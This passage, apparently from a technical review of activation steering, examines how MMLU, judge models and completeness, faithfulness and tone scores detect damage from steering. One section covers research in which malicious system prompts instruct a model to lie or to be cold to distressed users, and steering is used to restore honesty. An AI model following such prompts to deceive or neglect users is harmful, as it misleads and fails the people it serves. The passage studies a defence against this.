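| *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, main range | 2,000 | 26% to 81% | 2.25 points | 0.85 points |
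| Jafari and colleagues | About 14,000 (the full test set) | 40% to 73% | 0.71 points | 0.89 points |
| Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Noir*, spam steering of 1B models | 200, from four subjects | 22% to 29% | 9.5 points | 8.5 points |

Of the three studies from 2026, those with more test items found smaller changes. Noise would produce the same pattern, but the interventions also differed.

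The moral-foundations study steered 11 models along directions for concepts such as care and authority and used logit scoring. At steering strengths up to 0.20 of the typical size of an activation, no model lost more than 2.25 points. At 0.40, the largest loss was 5.20. At a strength of 0.20, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost up to 3.45 points when steered through sparse-autoencoder features, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary vector.

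The researchers chose 0.20 as their limit because MMLU scores held up to that point. The small losses within the range therefore partly reflect that choice, and fresh questions could show larger ones. Raj tested for this by keeping a second set of questions from each of his three tests. Of 55 settings that met the three-point limit on the first set, 11 failed it on the second. Some of the 11 may have failed through noise, because he used a strict criterion that required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit.

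The study by Jafari and colleagues has by far the most items, but it is less clear what they tested. Their method is a borderline case of steering. It trains small additional matrices that alter the model's attention calculations, so that the model changes its behaviour in response to a target concept named in its input. They don't mention naming a concept in the MMLU prompts. If they named none, the results show that adding the matrices does little harm to the model's MMLU score, but not that the model keeps its knowledge while being steered towards a concept.

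Bobe and colleagues built a system that automatically chooses where and how strongly to steer, and used it to improve spam and sentiment classification. Sentiment steering changed MMLU scores by at most 4 points. Spam steering changed the scores of the three models with about 1 billion parameters by −9.5, +8.5 and −2.5 points. The gain is very unlikely to mean that a vector for spotting spam taught a model any of MMLU's subjects. The models began near the score expected from guessing, where the difference between two independent sets of 200 guesses has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Bobe and colleagues acknowledge that these changes are noisy but still conclude that sentiment steering is well contained, which a stable score near the guessing level only weakly supports.

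Spam steering also lowered Mistral-7B's score by 10 points. That drop deserves more attention if the model started well above chance, as two Mistral models of the same size did in the moral-foundations study, scoring 56% and 58%.

### The case for keeping the test

Logit-scored MMLU is still useful because it takes little compute, so researchers can test many settings. The main check in the moral-foundations study covered 2,000 questions, nine strengths (including zero) and 11 models, or 198,000 answers. With 300 tokens of reasoning per answer, the models would have written about 59 million tokens. A developer could use the logit-scored test to discard strengths that do obvious harm, then test the rest with written answers.

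The scores are also easy to reproduce and compare. Logit scoring doesn't pick words at random, so a second run with the same software and settings should give the same result. The test uses the same questions at every steering strength, so a change in score between strengths can't come from some questions being harder than others.

The test detects disruption of knowledge and reasoning when the disruption is large enough. As steering strength rose from 0.10 to 0.40 in the negative direction, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.95, 2.15, 3.45 and 5.20 points. Such a steady decline is hard to attribute to noise. In one setting tested by Herbster and colleagues, MMLU scores fell by 16 points.

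Defenders of multiple-choice tests can add that the marking is objective. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses a judge model for its main evaluation and supplements it with two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The tested model's answer is the letter with the higher logit, so scoring these questions does not require a judge model.

However, even with objective marking, a change in score may not reflect a change in knowledge. Gao and colleagues built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected behaviour. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that had captured the idea of expected behaviour should have favoured whichever letter now stood for "expected", but under all five new assignments it pushed more strongly towards the old letter. Similarly, when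 they replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z, a vector that had favoured C now favoured Z. On another dataset, about everyday moral judgments, the meaning had the stronger effect, so the problem depends on the task.

A steering vector that pushes the model towards one answer letter could change an MMLU score without changing what the model knows. Among the items the model was unsure of, it would gain points on some where that letter was correct and lose points on others. Testers can reduce the effect by repeating the test with the options in different orders and averaging the results, as *Don't Lose Focus* did with three random orders.

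## Studies that measured the same steered model in several ways

Three studies from 2026 help show how much these limits matter in practice, because they ran a knowledge test and other measures on the same steered model. In two of them, MMLU scores fell by more than ten points, which is evidence against the idea that knowledge tests simply miss the damage from steering.

### Fourteen styles of answering exam questions

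*Mind the Performance Gap* examines Auto Steer, Goodfire's feature-steering tool. The user types a request such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates texts that fit the request and texts that don't, looks for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish the two, and sets new values for a few of those features.

The researchers wrote 14 requests, ten for everyday styles, such as concise, technical or empathetic, and four for behaviours related to safety, such as misleading and ambiguous. They drew three questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 171 in all, and had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B reason in writing before choosing an option. Both models answered under four conditions: without steering, with the request added to the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

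| Model and measure | No steering | Request in prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 points and the larger model's by 12. The smaller model's coherence rating fell to 2.24. A rating of 2 means a reader can pick out some relevant ideas but the answer lacks a suitable structure. Adding the request to the prompt did no measurable harm, but it also changed the behaviour less, raising the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much harm prompting would do if it changed the model's style as much as Auto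 Steer did.

The damage varied widely between requests. In the 8B model, steering towards an educational style cut accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing would give, and steering towards humour cut it to 32.2%. Steering towards concision left it at 60.8%, 3.3 points below the unsteered average. That is a difference of about six answers out of 171, which could easily be chance, so the study provides little evidence about the request most like the kitchen shop's conciseness vector. Most of the clear damage was so large that a developer would have noticed it after reading a few answers. The researchers also tested only one steering strength, the tool's default, so they could not see whether accuracy or coherence falls first as the strength rises from zero.

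The study scored every answer for both coherence and accuracy, so it is more informative about how closely the two are related. The correlation between them was 0.302 in the 8B model and 0.307 in the 70B model. Answers with a coherence score of 1 were correct 30–35% of the time, and answers with a score of 5 were correct 70–90% of the time. The measures overlap, but neither can replace the other, since 10–30% of even the most coherent answers were wrong.

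The paper treats this correlation as evidence that steering disrupts the reasoning itself and not only the wording, but the scoring makes that hard to establish. An answer counted as wrong if it lacked a valid tag marking the chosen option, and incoherent answers often lacked one. A model that retained the relevant knowledge but rambled without giving an answer would therefore score low on both accuracy and coherence. Reporting accuracy separately for answers with a valid tag would have helped to distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to finish the answer.

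### Steering a model back to honesty

Herbster and colleagues used steering to defend against malicious system prompts. The prompts told the model to lie, or to be cold towards users in distress, and the steering was meant to restore its honesty or compassion. They compared three methods on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and repeated the work on Qwen3.6-27B.

All three push activations along a single direction for the trait, but they differ in which tokens they push and how far. The ordinary method, Steer-With-Fixed-Coeff, adds the same vector to every token. The other two first compute ρ, which is how far along the direction a token's activation already lies, and compare it with a boundary m between the honest and the dishonest side. They leave a token alone if ρ is above m. If it is below, the target method (Steer-to-Target-Projection) moves the token to a fixed value s:

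h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂

The mirror method (Steer-to-Mirror-Projection) reflects the token across the boundary:

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. Suppose that m is 0, s is 10, and the mirror method uses α = 1. A token at −6 is clearly on the dishonest side, and the target method pushes it by 16 and the mirror method by 12. A token at −0.5 is only just on that side. The mirror method pushes it by 1, but the target method still pushes it by 10.5. In the target method, α sets how many standard deviations s lies above the average for honest replies. For honesty steering on Llama, α was 36.

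The researchers tried many layers and steering strengths and chose the combination that restored the trait most while keeping coherence at or above 90% of the baseline. A judge model scored coherence from 0 to 100, and the baseline was the same model with a benign system prompt and no steering. A setting that met this coherence requirement still lowered MMLU by 16 points.

| Method (Llama-3.3-70B) | MMLU, honesty steering | MMLU, compassion steering | AlpacaEval win rate, honesty steering | Repeated sentences late in a conversation, compassion steering |
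|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2 | 82.2 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Fixed vector | about 69 | about 75 | 0.09 | 85% |
| Target | 65.8 | 78.3 | 0.09 | 60% |
| Mirror | 78.9 | 82.1 | 0.42 | 40% |

In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to the same ordinary request, with a correction for length. A win rate of 0.50 means the judge has no overall preference. The win rates in the table come from *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*, the researchers' own summary. The researchers also ran MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups that a judge scores from 1 to 10. The mirror method stayed close to the baseline for both traits. The target method stayed close for compassion but declined for honesty, and the fixed vector fell below the baseline for both.

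Herbster and colleagues' claim that MMLU is the most steering-sensitive of these three benchmarks is doubtful, because the scales aren't comparable. A win rate of 0.09 means the judge preferred the unsteered answer roughly ten times out of eleven. Steering could have caused this by ruining most of the answers or by making nearly all of them slightly worse. The win rate measures how consistent a difference is, not how large, which makes it useful when the damage is small. A judge may also mark an answer down for a change that the steering was meant to make.

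The researchers attribute the 16-point loss to the target method steering inputs that needed no correction. On Llama, activations from ordinary questions lay near or below the honesty boundary even though they weren't dishonest. The target method moved those activations all the way to s, whereas the mirror method moved them only slightly. The results on Qwen fit this explanation, since honesty steering with the target method changed MMLU by no more than about 0.6 points. A more direct test would be to lower the boundary on Llama until it no longer included neutral tokens and see whether the MMLU score recovered. The researchers list the choice of boundary as an open question. They estimate a chance of about 40% that their methods can run permanently without calibration for each deployment.

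If they are right, the coherence rule failed because of the inputs. The researchers measured coherence on scenarios with a malicious system prompt, where the model needed steering, whereas MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions, where it didn't. So the contrast between the two scores doesn't show that a coherence judge misses damage that MMLU detects. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench help separate the effect of the input from the effect of the test, because they use ordinary requests, like MMLU, but score written answers, like the coherence judge. Both scores fell along with MMLU under honesty steering with the target method, so the kind of input probably mattered more than the kind of test.

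The coherence score was also weak because the judge rated fluency, grammar, structure and relevance, but not truth. Unsteered Qwen scored 95 for coherence when instructed to be honest and 94 when instructed to lie.

A later test on a third trait, toxicity, gave a similar result. When a fixed vector steered Llama away from insults, the model's coherence was 90.5, compared with 93.5 for the baseline, but its AlpacaEval win rate at the same strength was 0.06. The researchers steered at different layers for the two measurements (26 and 29), so the scores come from two similar steered models rather than the same one. Even so, a developer who checked only coherence would have had no reason to suspect that answers to ordinary requests had become so much worse.

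In long conversations, steering also made the model repeat itself more. The researchers had a second copy of the model play a distressed user for ten turns, and measured the share of sentences in each reply that closely resembled one from an earlier turn. Repetition reached 45% in an unsteered model with a compassionate prompt. The fixed vector raised this to 85%, and the coherence score fell from 90 to 70 over the ten turns. The target method raised it to 60%, while coherence stayed above 85. A judge still considered the replies coherent, even though a distressed user would have read much the same words of sympathy repeatedly. The honesty conversations lasted only five turns and showed less repetition, about 35% with the fixed vector.

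### Twenty-three methods and one composite score

SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest of the three evaluations. The team tested 23 methods, including two forms of prompting and two of weight training for comparison, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Each method was meant to bring a particular concept into the answer, and a judge model rated from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared.

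Eleven of the metrics measure side effects. Six come from tests of ability and truthfulness or from ratings of the text: MMLU, MATH (mathematics problems), SuperGLUE (language understanding), TruthfulQA, and the judge's ratings of fluency and relevance. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check. The remaining four cover social bias in two settings, jailbreaks and false refusals. Yang and colleagues combine them into one composite score:

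composite = (1/11) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)/sⱼ

Here xⱼ is the unsteered score on metric j, x′ⱼ is the steered score, and sⱼ is the length of the scale, which is 2 for the judge's ratings and 1 for all other metrics. The sign is reversed for metrics such as bias, where a high score is bad. A composite of 0.10 means scores worsened by an average of a tenth of their scales.

An average like this can make damage concentrated in one measure look small. If steering cut relevance by 0.66 points, a third of its scale, and changed nothing else, the composite would be only 0.03. Gains also cancel losses, which Siu and colleagues prevent in their entanglement score by squaring. The formula also gives knowledge less weight than it seems to. If a model's MMLU accuracy fell from 60% to chance, it would have lost everything the test can measure, but this would count as 0.35, compared with 1 for a fall from perfect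 fluency to none.

On this composite, no activation method beat prompt steering, in the sense of expressing the concept more strongly without doing more damage. One of the strongest methods was A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. Results for 50 concepts in English show what the extra effect cost in the larger model:

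| Method (Gemma-2-9B) | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering, text written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prompt steering, one fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean (difference of averages) | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ODESteer | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

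With DiffMean, which builds its vector much as Braun did, relevance fell almost as much as the concept rating rose. A developer who needs a very strong effect might still choose A-PSR over a tailored prompt and accept the loss of relevance. Some loss is also close to what the researchers asked for, since they used a fixed instruction to tell the model to bring in the concept even if it was unrelated to the question.

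The equal weights for the eleven metrics were arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When any mixture of weights was equally likely, over 99.8% of the sets had no other method that beat prompt steering on both counts, for either model. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, this was true of 89% of the sets for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. The shop is closer to the second case because it cares much more about some kinds of damage than others.

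### Metrics that rank the methods differently

The composite also hides disagreement between the metrics. In the table, for example, a single judge model rated the same replies for relevance and fluency. A developer would prefer the fixed instruction to ODESteer based on fluency alone, but the reverse based on relevance alone, even though ODESteer had hardly any target effect.

Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each side-effect metric and correlated the rankings. Agreement was mixed in the 2B model and generally stronger in the 9B model. False refusals were an exception, correlating weakly or negatively with most other metrics. The researchers compared each method at the strength that gave it the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. This ruled out settings with very poor fluency or relevance, but not settings with a poor MMLU score.

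They suspect that floor effects explain the weaker agreement in the smaller model, since steering can't lower its score on items it already failed. The 9B model can solve harder items that draw on several abilities, so damage to a shared ability would lower several scores together. This explanation is plausible but untested. Noise could also have contributed, since the suite used 10,000 MMLU items for each setting but only 1,000 MATH problems, and small errors can swap the ranks of two similar methods. One way to check for a floor effect would be to compare the rankings on only the items that the unsteered model answers correctly.

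At low strengths, some methods also raised the 2B model's MMLU score. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so small disturbances do not raise the score in general. Yang and colleagues think the added concept interacts with the ability being tested. If so, the average MMLU score over 500 concepts may stay level while some concepts raise the score and others lower it.

None of the 15 metrics covers completeness because of how the judge model was instructed. For fluency, it had to rate the text while "disregarding its completeness, relevance, coherence with any broader context, or informativeness". For relevance, it had to consider only the topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". Suppose a customer asks the shop how to return a kettle, and the steered assistant answers, "Pack it in its box and post it to our warehouse within 30 days," but leaves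 out the return code that the parcel needs. The answer should still score 2 out of 2 on both scales because it is fluent and on topic.

Changing the judge's instructions would not be enough, because the models had to stop after 128 tokens, or about 100 English words. Many answers to open-ended requests would have been cut off, and a judge scoring completeness would have marked them down with or without steering. MATH and IFEval allowed 1,024 tokens, but a program checked only the final answer on MATH and only explicit requirements, such as a word count, on IFEval.

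### Strength, inputs and scoring

These results contradict the general claim that knowledge tests miss the damage from steering. MMLU scores fell clearly under Auto Steer, and they showed a problem with honesty steering that a coherence check had missed. For honesty steering on Llama, MMLU and AlpacaEval both showed that the mirror method did far less harm than the other two. None of the three studies documents a clear case in which MMLU stayed level while written answers became much worse. The evidence for that pattern comes from other work, such as Raj's, in which models that stayed within a three-point limit on multiple-choice tests sometimes failed to stop writing.

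The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the size of an MMLU loss is a poor guide to what users will experience. Compassion steering with the target method lowered MMLU scores by about 4 points, which a developer with a five-point tolerance would have accepted. At or near the same setting, the share of repeated sentences in long conversations rose from 45% to 60%. The fixed vector lowered MMLU scores by about 7 points, which gives little indication that the model repeats 85% of its sentences.

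Steering strength probably explains much of the difference between studies that found large MMLU losses and those that found almost none. Auto Steer's default setting was strong enough to make many answers incoherent, and a model that can't write a coherent argument will also do badly on exam questions that require one. With weaker steering, results can differ more from one measure to another. The concise style reduced accuracy so little that the drop could be due to chance, and some weak vectors in SteerScope improved the score.

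The choice of test inputs matters because steering that is harmless on inputs that need it can still do damage on others. Herbster and colleagues would have missed the loss on Llama if they had tested only the malicious prompts they designed the steering for. The shop's developer faces a similar risk, since a conciseness vector also acts on replies that were already short. If a customer asks whether a pan is dishwasher-safe, and the unsteered assistant would have answered in one sentence, the only thing left to cut is the warning about the pan's wooden handle. The test set should include such questions as well as those that used to produce long replies.

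The effect of scoring is harder to isolate. Auto Steer measured losses on written reasoning, where rambling or a missing answer tag counts as an error. SteerScope used logit scoring, which can't detect either problem. But the two studies also used different models, methods and strengths, so comparing their results can't show how much the scoring contributed. Measuring that would require scoring the same steered model both ways at several strengths, on neutral inputs and on inputs that call for steering.

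Such an experiment wouldn't reveal a missing return code or a cold reply unless it also measured completeness or tone. Of the measures in these studies, AlpacaEval comes closest, because a judge compares two answers and may reject one for leaving something out or sounding unfriendly. But the win rate doesn't record the reason, so a developer who sees it fall still has to find out what went wrong.

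## Measuring tone, completeness and faithfulness in written answers

When a win rate falls, a tester can look for the cause by scoring completeness, faithfulness and tone separately.

Suppose a customer tells the kitchen shop that the kettle delivered on Monday is too big and asks how to send it back. Besides the 30-day limit, the return code and the postage, the shop's policy requires unwanted items to be unused. The shop refunds the price within ten days of receiving the returned item, but refunds the original delivery charge only if the item was faulty. With the conciseness vector switched on, the assistant replies: "Send the kettle back unused within 30 days of delivery. You pay the postage. Once it arrives, we'll refund the price and delivery charge within ten days."

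The reply is fluent, on topic and pleasantly short. It also leaves out the return code and promises money that the customer won't get.

### Completeness: list the required points first

Before reading any answers, the tester lists what a customer in this position needs to know. For the kettle there are five points: the deadline, the rule that the kettle must be unused, the return code, who pays the postage, and when the refund arrives. A scorer then marks each point as covered or missing:

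completeness = required points covered / required points

The unsteered answer covers all five points and scores 1. The steered answer omits the return code, so it scores 4/5, or 0.8.

It is better to write the list of required points before reading any answers. A tester who has read the unsteered answer will tend to treat everything in it as required, including the padding, so any shorter answer automatically loses. A tester who has read the steered answer may decide that the code was only a detail. The policy and the shop's records of returns that went wrong are better starting points. Someone who opens parcels in the warehouse may well write a better list than the developer.

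The tester must also set some rules in advance. Each list should fit the customer, since someone with a faulty kettle doesn't pay the postage. The tester must decide whether "see our returns page" covers all five points or none of them. If an answer wrongly gives a deadline of 60 days, the scorer could mark the deadline as missing, or count it as covered and leave the error to the faithfulness check. Either rule works as long as the scorer applies it to both models.

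The formula gives every point equal weight, although a customer who doesn't know the refund date loses much less than one whose parcel the warehouse can't identify. If steered answers to 200 questions about returns average 0.8, the code could be missing from all of them or from none. The tester should therefore mark some points as critical and report how many answers miss at least one of these.

A multiple-choice item would not have revealed the omission. The steered model still picks the return code when given the same policy and asked what a customer must write on the parcel (the order date, the return code, a phone number or nothing). Because the item asks about the code and lists it as an option, it doesn't test whether the model would mention the code to a customer who didn't know there was one.

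### Faithfulness: check each claim against the source

To measure faithfulness, a checker splits the answer into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own, then compares each claim with the source.

| Claim in the steered answer | What the policy shows |
|---|---|
| The kettle must be unused | Supported |
| The customer has 30 days from delivery | Supported |
| The customer pays the postage | Supported |
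| The shop refunds the price | Supported |
| The shop refunds the delivery charge | Contradicted, since the kettle is not faulty |
| The refund comes within ten days of the parcel's arrival | Supported |

The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Here it is 5/6, or about 0.83. The unsteered answer had explained that the shop refunds the delivery charge only for faulty items. Steering removed that condition, which made the statement false. This is a risk when a model shortens its answers. A checker must also keep a condition attached to its claim, because splitting "we refund the delivery charge if the item is faulty" into two parts would show an error that isn't there.

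The number of claims depends on how finely the checker splits the text. The same person or program should therefore split both models' answers, with the identity of each answer's model hidden.

The share of supported claims also depends on the answer's length. One error among six claims gives 0.83, but one among twelve gives 0.92, so a concise answer scores lower than a long one with the same number of errors. Testers can avoid this problem by also reporting the number of unsupported claims per answer. A model can also get a high faithfulness score by writing almost nothing. For example, "Send it back within 30 days of delivery" has a perfect faithfulness score but covers only one of five required points. Testers should therefore always report faithfulness and completeness together.

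Faithfulness to a source is different from truth. If the shop has extended its deadline to 60 days but nobody has updated the system prompt, "30 days" is faithful but false. A remark that kettles need descaling in hard-water areas is true but isn't in the returns policy. Counting such additions separately from contradictions is useful because some are harmless.

Researchers also call written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose the assistant writes that it is refusing a return because the 30 days have passed, but it would have refused anyway because the customer swore. Every claim in the reasoning might agree with the policy and the order record, so checking the claims against those sources wouldn't reveal the problem. A tester would have to remove the swearing, or change the delivery date, and see whether the decision changed.

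A judge model can do some of the checking. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge and human raters scored the factuality of 100 answers to questions that required combining several facts. Their scores had a correlation of 0.88 and nearly equal averages, 3.21 for the judge and 3.17 for the people. But they were rating whole answers, so the results don't show how often the judge would be right about a single claim, such as the one about the delivery charge.

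### Tone: compare unlabelled pairs

The developer can't look up in a policy document whether a reply is too cold, but can make the question more definite by naming features that a reader can observe. For the customer whose second kettle also arrived broken, the reader can check whether the reply acknowledges that this is the second time, whether it apologises, and whether it gives a bare order such as "Send it back".

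Some evidence suggests that definite criteria help. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares a judge model's scores with human scores for 432 steered outputs. The correlation was 0.95 for the most narrowly specified traits and 0.83 for the broadest. The scores measured how well steering produced the target trait, so this is indirect evidence about judging damage.

A reply can contain an apology and still sound sarcastic, so checking for such features is not enough to measure tone. A second step is to show raters the customer's message with the steered and unsteered replies, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which reply is more considerate, or whether they are tied. Small differences are easier to see when raters compare two replies than when they rate each one alone, since both might seem polite enough separately.

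Random order matters because raters may favour a position. Suppose they choose the reply on the left 60% of the time when both replies are equally considerate. If the unsteered reply is always on the left, it wins about 60 of 100 comparisons despite being no better. Random order brings this back to about 50. With a judge model, the tester can run every pair in both orders and count a win only when the same reply wins both times. The share of verdicts that change with the order is a rough measure of how much position influences the judge.

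A rater who notices that the return code is missing may also mark the reply down for tone. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to limit this when people rate steered text. Raters first see only the response and score its fluency. They then see the instruction and score how well the response follows it, and finally see the target concept and score how clearly it appears. They can't change earlier scores. The shop could first show raters the customer's message and the replies and collect tone ratings, then reveal the list of required points, and finally the policy.

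### Steered summaries that contradict the article

Summaries suit this kind of measurement because each one can be checked against its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors were differences of averages, as in Braun's earlier work, and targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Steering strengths ranged from −5 to 5, and most settings used 250 documents.

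The researchers measured quality automatically. Some measures used only the summary. Perplexity is high when another language model predicts the text poorly, and the share of distinct word pairs falls when the text repeats itself. Other measures compared the summary with a reference written by a person. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, so it gives some credit for paraphrase.

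Scores on both kinds of measure got much worse at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. Toxicity steering did substantial damage beyond a strength of 1, and larger models generally held up better. Braun and colleagues report that the models first invented facts that suited the steering, then at higher strengths repeated words associated with it. In one example, the unsteered model wrote that people had criticised the airline Finnair over its claims about flying in Ukrainian airspace. Steered towards positive sentiment, the same model produced a readable summary on roughly the right subject, but wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

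To check for such inventions, the researchers took 25 news summaries for each setting and counted contradictions of the article by hand.

| Model and steered property | α = −1.5 | Unsteered | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For Llama 8B, ROUGE and BERTScore stayed level under sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5, while the number of contradictions counted by hand rose from one to three or four. An increase this small could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence about the larger model. The smaller model's counts more than doubled in both directions, which is harder to attribute to chance. Measures of overlap would miss such errors because a change such as replacing "criticised" with "praised" reverses the meaning of a sentence but leaves most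 of its words in place.

The overlap measures can also fall when nothing is wrong. Braun and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-5 mini, rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness and fluency at each strength of readability steering:

| Strength (α) | Faithfulness (judge) | Fluency (judge) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
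| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At a strength of 1, BERTScore fell from 0.60 to 0.54, while the judge's faithfulness score barely changed. The steering was meant to simplify the wording, which probably made the summaries less like the references. The researchers take the table as support for their automatic measures, and the scores broadly fall together at high strengths. But at low strengths, where subtle damage would occur, BERTScore is a poor substitute for checking the facts.

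The judge may also have marked garbled text as unfaithful even when it contradicted nothing. At a strength of 1.5, the faithfulness score fell by 0.09 and fluency fell by 0.29, but the hand count found only one extra contradiction in the 1B model and none in the 8B model. This comparison is loose because the two checks may not have used the same models and articles. A claim-by-claim check would help to distinguish garbled text from unfaithful text, since the judge would have to identify a particular false statement.

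The researchers also asked for each property in the prompt, without steering the activations. Prompting hardly changed the automatic quality measures. In small models, it usually affected the property less than a strong vector did. For example, on a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 1B's sentiment score rose from −0.08 to 0.27 with a prompt for positive sentiment, to 0.20 with the vector at a strength of 1, and to 0.79 with the vector at a strength of 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong.

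Combining the prompt with the steering vector gave the strongest control. Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of roughly 0.5 in either direction with the prompt and a vector strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. Since damage grows with strength, Braun and colleagues consider the combination the best compromise. Steering only the tokens whose activations did not yet show the property strongly also reduced the damage, but it weakened the effect.

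The evidence that prompting preserves quality is incomplete because the hand count covered only the vectors. For prompting, the evidence comes mostly from measures of overlap, repetition and predictability, which can miss contradictions. An instruction to emphasise positive outcomes might also lead a model to invent some. Counting contradictions in 25 prompted summaries per setting would have checked for this with little effort.

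### How far judge models can be trusted

Reading every answer by hand is slow, so most testers use a judge model. They should treat it as a measuring instrument that can miss small differences and make errors.

The most widely copied design in steering research comes from *AxBench* (2025). The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a score of 0, 1 or 2, separately for the target concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

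overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Here C, I and F are the scores for concept, instruction and fluency, and the overall score is zero if any of them is zero. A high concept score therefore can't make up for complete nonsense, but it can still offset milder damage. If steering raises C from 1 to 2 and lowers F from 2 to 1, with I at 2 throughout, the overall score stays at 1.5, so a tester looking for damage needs the separate scores.

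A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how well the people agree with each other. If two people's scores correlate at only 0.5, a judge whose scores also correlate at 0.5 with each person's agrees with them about as well as another person would. That is a fair argument for using the judge, but a single score from either a person or the judge would still be noisy.

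Averaging over several people helps. If one rater's errors are unrelated to another's, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between two raters. With r = 0.5 and five raters, the reliability is 0.83. Running one judge model five times helps less, because it has the same biases each time.

A judge can also agree well with people overall but fail on subtle damage. Reliability is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the texts:

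reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

If a test set mixes excellent and terrible texts, the real variance might be 4 and the error variance 1, so reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If mild steering leaves texts that differ only slightly, the real variance might be 0.5, and the same error variance lowers reliability to 0.33. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) contains a likely example. Fifteen people rated the analogies in steered and unsteered explanations, using the same instructions as the judge. They ranked the conditions as the judge had, but agreement was weaker for Llama, where steering had changed the text least. A judge's correlation with human ratings on strongly steered outputs is therefore poor support for using it on weakly steered ones.

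Judges may also miss moderate faults. For *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers scored 1,200 steered texts themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their scores agreed reasonably well with the judge's on the concept and on fluency, but less well on following instructions. In 176 cases they gave the text a 1 because it was only weakly connected to the instruction, while the judge gave it a 2. Apart from these cases, agreement was close to that on the other scales. Subtle damage often consists of a drop from 2 to 1, so a judge that scores this way would miss much of it.

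A finer rating scale may help. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judge models and found that they rated dialogue more reliably on a five-point scale than on a three-point one. Across judges and criteria, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three points and from 0.90 to 0.95 with five. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. The procedures for completeness and faithfulness get finer scores by adding up many yes-or-no decisions. If an answer must cover five required points, for example, it can get six possible scores, and the tester can see which decision lowered the score.

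The main purpose of the study was to find out whether judges are stable. Item response theory, which examiners use to study exams, estimates a student's ability and the behaviour of each question together. Choi and colleagues put the text in the student's place and the judge's instructions in the question's place. They made three trivial changes to the instructions, adding typing errors, line breaks or a few synonyms, and fitted this model:

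P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − bₖ)])

Here θ is the quality of the text, and bₖ is the quality at which the judge gives a score of k or higher half the time. The number a measures how sharply the judge separates texts just above bₖ from texts just below it. Rewording the instructions can change a and bₖ but not θ, because the text is the same.

The researchers required that the spread in quality among texts with the same score vary by less than 10% between wordings, and that reliability be at least 0.7. None of the seven judges met both requirements on every criterion. Only GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout met both on whether a summary is consistent with its source, the criterion closest to faithfulness. Reliability on this criterion ranged from 0.55 to 0.91. One possible reason for the low values is that most of the summaries were faithful, which would leave little real variation to detect.

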